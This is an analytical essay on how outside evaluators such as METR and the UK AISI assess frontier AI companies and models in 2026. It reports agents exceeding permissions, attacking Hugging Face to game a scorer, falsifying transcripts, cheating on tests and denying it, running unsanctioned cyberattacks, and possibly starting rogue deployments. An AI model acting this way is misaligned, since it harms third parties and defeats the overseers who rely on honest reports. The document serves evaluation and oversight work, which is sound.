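The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, picked the panel for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns, among them Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The reviewers are open about their views, and the Institute quotes Krueger on the edition's web page calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

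The Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also concedes that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that seven people can't cover every relevant subject. Reviewers without conflicts of interest can still have strong opinions, and it would be difficult to find seven experts on AI risk who don't.

A worried panel will probably grade every company severely, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades. Seven optimists might have given Anthropic an A-, but they would have had less reason to rank it below Mistral. The choice of domains could also distort the ranking, since a convener less concerned about human extinction might not have included existential safety. As a rough check, removing that domain from the winter scores raises every company's score and moves Anthropic from a C+ to a B- (2.96), but doesn't change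 the ranking. The headline "nobody scored above a C+" therefore depends on including a domain in which no company got better than a D.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are harder to defend. One is whether a company completed the Future of Life Institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can reasonably decline to endorse an advocacy group's statement and still be open with the public. The effect on the grades may be small, but nobody can calculate it without fixed weights.

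Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because businesses that download these models can add whatever safety controls they need. Reviewers do see a note that Mistral's released models have no safeguards that resist tampering. But Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading model. On a benchmark of whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai has the best score of any company tested, 0.94, and Mistral has the worst, 0.40. So openness doesn't explain Mistral's low score on that benchmark, although testing the bare model leaves out any controls that customers add.

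### Asking for probabilities instead of grades

Letter grades are an imprecise way to collect expert opinion, because a C can mean different things to different people. In structured expert elicitation, the organiser asks for numerical estimates about an event defined precisely enough that anyone can later check whether it happened. For example, experts might estimate the probability that a given model will help an amateur carry out a cyberattack costing more than $100 million within two years.

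In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, panel members answer alone and give their reasons. The organiser shows everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and members may then revise their own. This keeps much of the benefit of discussion, since a good argument can still change minds, but members don't know which arguments came from prominent experts. The organiser should publish the first round as well as the last, because people sometimes move towards the group's answer only to avoid standing out.

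The results depend heavily on how the question is worded and what the organiser does with the answers. The Anthropic staff survey that METR criticised was a kind of elicitation. Anthropic followed up only with the more worried participants, so changes to their answers could only lower the estimate.

Combining probabilities is harder than combining grades, because a single large answer can dominate. Suppose seven experts put the chance of that cyberattack at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The average is about 7% and the median is 1%. A regulator that tolerates a chance of up to 2% should therefore act if it uses the average, but not if it uses the median.

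Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. That works best where experts get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the test questions have to be about something else, such as benchmark scores. An expert who predicts those accurately may be no better than others at predicting attacks.

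In the example, the decision depends on the expert who said 40%. That person may have misread the question, or may be the only one of the seven who has watched the model break into a network. The organiser can ask which is true, and readers can raise the same question if the report prints all seven answers with their reasons.

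## Working inside the company: staff, records and internal systems

If only one of seven experts has watched a model break into a network, that expert probably works for the developer. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. An evaluator with inspector access can examine those models too.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that only the company used was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An outside tester with an ordinary account could not have learned what that model would do, however good the tests.

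An evaluator inside the company can also find out how much work the staff hand over to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), what has gone wrong, and how the company trained its models. Evaluators need to know about the training to interpret what a model writes. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. If a developer had trained a model to make its reasoning look harmless, the reasoning would be much weaker evidence, and an evaluator might not be able to tell from reading it. To find out, the evaluator has to ask the people who ran the training or look at their records.

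### From the scope to the refusals

The evaluator and the company first agree on which models, period and questions the evaluation will cover, and on what the evaluator may publish. It is better to settle the publishing terms before the work starts, because afterwards the evaluator can no longer threaten to turn down the work.

Anthropic offers evaluators three levels of access, according to Reuters. Those on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those on the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR has the highest level, which adds access much like an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

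Even METR isn't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The last exclusion could be a problem, because an evaluator who can't see the architecture would have to take the company's word that its models can't do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. Earlier in 2026, METR used information about architecture to establish this for the leading models, and it is a large part of the case for reading their written reasoning.

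Next the evaluator requests records. Documents that staff wrote for their own use are especially valuable because they were not written to persuade outsiders. For its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of a critique by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Investigating an incident requires more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks an investigator needs: the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. A deeper investigation would involve retraining models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

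Evaluators read at least some of the records before they interview staff, so that they know what to ask. Staff can tell them things that may not be written down, such as why the company made a decision or what they expect a model to do next month. An engineer is less likely to criticise a safety test while a manager is listening. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

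The evaluator then compares what people said with the data. Sometimes this only requires counting, which is how METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. If staff say a safeguard works, the evaluator can ask to test it. METR employees spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI testing the software that monitors the companies' own agents, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both.

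Finally, the evaluator records which requests the company refused. Without this record, "we found no evidence of other incidents" could mean that the evaluator searched all the logs, or that the company never handed them over. A useful entry includes the request, the company's reason for refusing it, and the conclusion the refusal weakened. If the company won't let the evaluator describe the missing material, the evaluator can at least say whether its absence affected the conclusions.

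### The Frontier Risk Report

Most evaluations before 2026 looked at one model around the time of its release. METR thought this was the wrong way to study loss of control, because an AI agent can do harm inside a company before the public sees the model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company as a whole, repeat the assessments periodically, and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

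The first exercise ran from February to March 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that negotiated the agreements for METR, the public report is over 300 pages long, and each company also received its own private report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which it wrote for its supporters, describes how the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. METR organised the evidence around whether agents could cause harm, whether they would try to, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

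METR tested capability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth.

METR relied mostly on real incidents to judge whether agents would try to misbehave. These came from system cards, private disclosures by the companies, and METR's own tests, in which agents had cheated. METR rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to avoid detection). METR was able to give little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour only because the companies supplied real cases.

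METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Robert Wiblin, who discussed the report for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

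METR concluded that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work for catching harmful behaviour. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of such behaviour. One researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company for three weeks, and METR judged from this that current models would have great difficulty defeating it.

METR's overall conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

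METR regards this as a stronger statement than its earlier projects could support, which seems fair because it covers the models the companies were actually using. But parts of it still rely on what the companies told METR. They said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but a company could be wrong about the side effects of its own training. METR also counted the absence of worse incidents as evidence. That is reasonable if the companies would have noticed and reported such incidents, but a company that checks its agents' work carelessly will have fewer to report. The conclusions also describe "AI companies" collectively, so a reader can't tell which of the four has the most to fix. The private reports presumably include more detail on that.

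### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR published its list of what incident investigators need. The next evening, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had invited the evaluators for two days. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI asked them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they warned readers that the data were incomplete. This led OpenAI to invite them again on 15 and 16 August and give them a fuller set of transcripts.

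It also helped them correct their own mistakes. The agents' messages were full of the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators at first took to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

The evidence came from two main sources. One was more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

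The investigators concluded from the agents' reasoning that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had been given accidentally impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. They had also misunderstood it, expecting a check on their methods that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. News of the attack could easily have suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Telling these two motives apart matters to anyone designing such a test, and would have been very hard to do from outside.

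The weakest part of the investigation was the reading of transcripts. To get through 1,300 in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, Greenblatt called the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

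How much this matters depends on the claim. The number of messages on the board is a count of files, so a bad summary can't change it much. The sorting of messages by purpose is less reliable. The investigators' AI classifier was so poor at telling two kinds of activity apart that they merged the categories. For some questions, they used small random samples. In one, 9 of 30 agents (30%) had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent, but with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

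The agents under investigation had also falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Even a completely honest company could therefore have handed over false evidence, whereas inspectors usually worry that the company itself might have altered the records.

OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI described some of these in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. The public has only the company's account of those subjects.

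OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers still have to trust them on this, but the claim is specific, and the investigators would be embarrassed if it turned out to be false.

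The investigators were also unusually open about the pressure they felt. METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 in credits for running models. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might make companies less willing to let outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. In the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes and doesn't depend on airlines to invite it back. The reader thought legislators should consider requiring such access after serious incidents if companies wouldn't offer it.

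### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI-assisted research, the point where AI speeds up its work enough to make two years of progress in one. It plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. The company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to look into the question (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

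METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, amounts of code written, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews on topics that it and Anthropic had agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met with METR frequently, collected data and gave feedback on the analysis, so METR depended on them a good deal.

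The main measurement uses an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

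Unreleased models affected METR's result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training the last in September or October. Anthropic published its own estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

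The interviews and surveys gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. The staff estimate and a much smaller overall speedup could therefore both be roughly right.

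METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, a doubling adds 100% to the old pace and AI accounts for 80 points of that, so without AI Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is very uncertain about the 80%, and its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

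The doubling itself is also open to doubt. The index measures tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. However, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result probably doesn't come from wishful analysis.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, but also values well below it. Cotra, who was not on the team, read her colleagues' report and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with other internal data, which outsiders could not have done with the public version alone. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring",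 according to Scripps News.

Readers can't check this evidence either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down and the detailed description of the data. METR kept the right to describe its level of access in general terms, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, as many did.

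Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. The argument is serious, but also very convenient for a company with competitors. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material is commercially sensitive and how much would help others go faster. The embedded METR team that started in October has better terms, since Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute them.

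### What readers have to take on trust

When a company refuses a request outright, the evaluator knows that evidence is missing. It is harder to notice when the company has selected favorable evidence, such as the tidiest logs or the most optimistic staff. The November 2026 agreements let OpenAI choose which staff some of its evaluators may interview. An evaluator can reduce the problem by picking at random from a list of everything that exists, or by asking each interviewee who else would know and who would disagree, but neither method works if the company can reject the names.

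Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several competitors is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would want to know about both incidents before deciding whether to hand over training data.

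Testimony is much weaker evidence by the time it reaches the public, as the interviews at Anthropic show. Readers learn that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet work by itself on the most important parts of training, and that researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. They don't learn how many people said so, or whether those people design the training or only use the results. An evaluator often can't quote them, since a distinctive remark from one of 15 people could identify the speaker to their employer. But it could usually publish how many people it interviewed, how many agreed, who chose them, and whether any managers were present.

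Outsiders can't repeat the work, and that is the hardest loss to repair. A sceptic can rerun METR's tests on a model that anyone can download, but would need Anthropic's data and permission to check the 80%. A second evaluator with the same access could check it, preferably one that hadn't seen METR's answer. Thezvi takes up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give the unredacted report to people who don't depend on the company's goodwill. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders can test them and check the scores it gave METR. That would check part of the doubling, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI.

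## Running independent tests

Sceptics who can't see Anthropic's internal data can still test a model, but they have to make choices that can change the result as much as switching models would.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced all of these choices in a test it published in December 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness, and told AI agents to take administrative control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. How much these results should worry a real company depends on how AISI set up the test.

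### Which version of the model

A company developing a model has several versions of it, including checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and often a version without refusal training. An evaluator who tests before release can give a warning in time, but the developer may change the model after the test. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Stricter safeguards would make the model harder to misuse but wouldn't reduce its underlying capabilities. An evaluator worried about other changes can repeat a small part of the test after release.

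The evaluator's conclusions also depend on how closely it can examine the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't define it in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels in January:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What the evaluator can conclude |
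|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off; use a version without refusal training | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, and brief statements about internal test results | Basic assurance; finds mostly obvious problems |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also a detailed description of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well the safeguards resist attack |
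| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal computations | Also full internal test reports and transcripts | Probably the most accurate assessment, including checks for hidden abilities and of the developer's own results |

At AL1, an evaluator can report problems it finds but can't be very confident that no others exist. If a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator that asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator could read the probability of that answer directly. It could also train the model on examples of a dangerous task. If the model still fails after that training, it probably lacks the ability.

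AL3 could help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The evidence comes from models with public weights, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed model.

All three access levels require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as current best practice, but report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Many tests of leading models are therefore too short to meet even the lowest level. The researchers used public information, so they may have missed better arrangements that companies kept private. A company can also give more access in one respect than in another, so listing the access an evaluator received is more useful than claiming a level.

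### Safeguards on or off

AISI turned the safeguards off for Zero Energy, as it had for a September test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

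Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. When the model asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation.

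The 29.2% figure applies when people use the model without the filters, perhaps inside the company, or when the filters fail. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so an evaluator would have to repeat the test with the classifiers on to estimate the risk from an ordinary customer's agent.

Both results are useful even if the filters work well. If the filters stopped 19 out of 20 attacks, about 1.5% of Astra's runs would still end in a completed attack, compared with 0.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Detecting that difference with the filters on might take hundreds of runs, and a developer that saw only filtered results could miss how much more it now depended on its filters.

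OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The safeguards can't explain the reversal, since they were off in both tests. But the tasks were different, and OpenAI may have corrected the kind of misbehaviour it already knew about but not the kind AISI tested for. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

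An older study, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), shows how misleading either kind of test can be by itself. It tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%.

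GPT-4o and o1 would look equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone, as would o1 and Gemini on the refusal test alone. But if someone stole o1 and Gemini and removed their refusals, o1 would be more useful to them. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the filters, which was only a proxy for what an unprotected model could do.

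If the safeguards are on, the evaluator also has to decide how hard to try to bypass them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a method that worked across a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Readers can't easily interpret a report that safeguards held up unless they also know how long skilled people spent attacking them.

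### Tools and effort

An AI agent works through a long task by producing tokens (short pieces of text), and the evaluator usually limits how many it may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%.

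The effect is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. A low limit stops the model on the longest tasks first, and a task cut off by the limit is scored the same as one the model can't do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped a run like that about 3% of the way through.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit can hide progress. AISI's estimated trend for the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. But extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit.

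According to METR (2026), a single score at a reasonable budget is fine if spending more hardly changes it, but if the score keeps rising, the evaluator needs a measure that accounts for spending. An evaluator without the budget to continue can still report the score as a lower bound.

Giving agents more tools can make a test more realistic but less safe. In an earlier exercise with seven models, AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. The agents' instructions named the networks they could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI later disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI identified the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause. For Zero Energy, AISI kept the internet off. This was safer, but the agents couldn't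 look anything up or download tools, so they may have done worse than an attacker's agent would.

### How many runs

AI agents don't do the same thing every time, so one run is weak evidence of how reliable they are. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 out of 11, not counting one run that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. Even a model that succeeds 80% of the time would complete all 12 runs in about 7% of such tests.

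AISI disclosed the interrupted run, which matters because an evaluator that drops runs after seeing the results can produce almost any score it wants.

The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the results of the runs. Irregular, a commercial evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long cyberattack scenarios. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 59%, but that it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, but someone who relies on the model to test their own defences will care more about the average.

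The gap between the two measures grows with the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A report that a model "solved" a scenario therefore needs to include the number of attempts. The same problem arises with time and cost. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50. This was presumably one of its best runs, since the time and cost were about a third of the median.

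Models are harder to compare when some have had more runs than others. On an older AISI network, several models had an average of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens, while others had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that. AISI marks on its chart where the samples become smaller, so readers can see which comparisons to treat with more caution.

### What counts as success

In Zero Energy, models succeeded if they obtained the credentials that control the research systems, and they didn't have to steal anything afterwards. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The runs therefore show that the models could take over the research systems from a position partly inside the network,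 but not that AI can hack a well-defended company.

A pass can also be misleading if the model cheated. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's rates of attempted cheating in cyber tests: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

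Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also had staff read transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results.

Transcripts can also reveal the opposite mistake. A model that refuses a task, or whose tools break, gets the same score as one that can't do it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which covers 6,390 transcripts, reports both problems. If a report counts refusals as inability, its readers may think a model is harmless when it only declined to help.

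### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and got three very different answers. To measure a time horizon, METR runs a model on software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

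GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
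| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. A model makes 20 attempts at tasks that would take a person 30 hours. It solves 6 and fails 8 without cheating, and passes the other 6 by cheating. Its success rate is 30% (6 out of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 43% (6 out of 14) if the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating, and 60% (12 out of 20) if cheating counts as success. Based on these tasks alone, the model's 50% horizon would be below 30 hours under the first two rules and above it under the third.

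METR counts cheating as failure by default. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know how long a task they can give the model and still expect an honest solution. It may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it.

Dropping the runs in which the model cheated is an attempt to measure what it can do without cheating. This works if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. But if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the evaluator discards likely failures, and the estimate will be too high. In METR's test, dropping these runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

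The third rule measures how long the tasks are that the model can get past the scorer by any means. That could interest someone who plans to check an AI agent's work automatically. It is a poor measure of software skill, because a model can pass a 100-hour task by finding the answer in a badly protected file, which takes less skill than doing the work. The figure is also far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

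METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on METR having detected the cheating, since any cheating it missed would count as honest success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The confidence intervals don't account for these problems. The standard rule's interval ends at 40 hours, below the 71 hours that METR got by changing the rule.

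METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The most important conclusion therefore relied partly on evidence from OpenAI, although METR had run its own test. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's text.

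METR found some of the model's misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had detected incidents internally and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether they had, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

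### Testing without the developer's help

OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. An evaluator with an ordinary account gets only the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent the evaluator from doing enough runs. The test also comes too late to affect the release. But the evaluator can choose its own questions and publish without the company's approval.

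Models with public weights are an exception. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards, examine its internal computations and repeat someone else's test.

Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. In cyber tests in summer 2026, AISI found recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. AISI thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its tests for them, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open models can also cost less to test. A 100-million-token test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

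Someone who tests a closed model without permission also takes a legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes terms of service that prohibit safety research, so a researcher who tries to get past a model's restrictions could lose their account or face legal action. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have better protection, partly because many companies offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to act against researchers who follow certain rules.

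In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor for AI testing. The leading companies had already promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But the researchers who proposed the safe harbor examined the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. They still found this in February 2025, when Stanford HAI urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in autumn 2026 is for evaluators they choose, so it doesn't protect other researchers.

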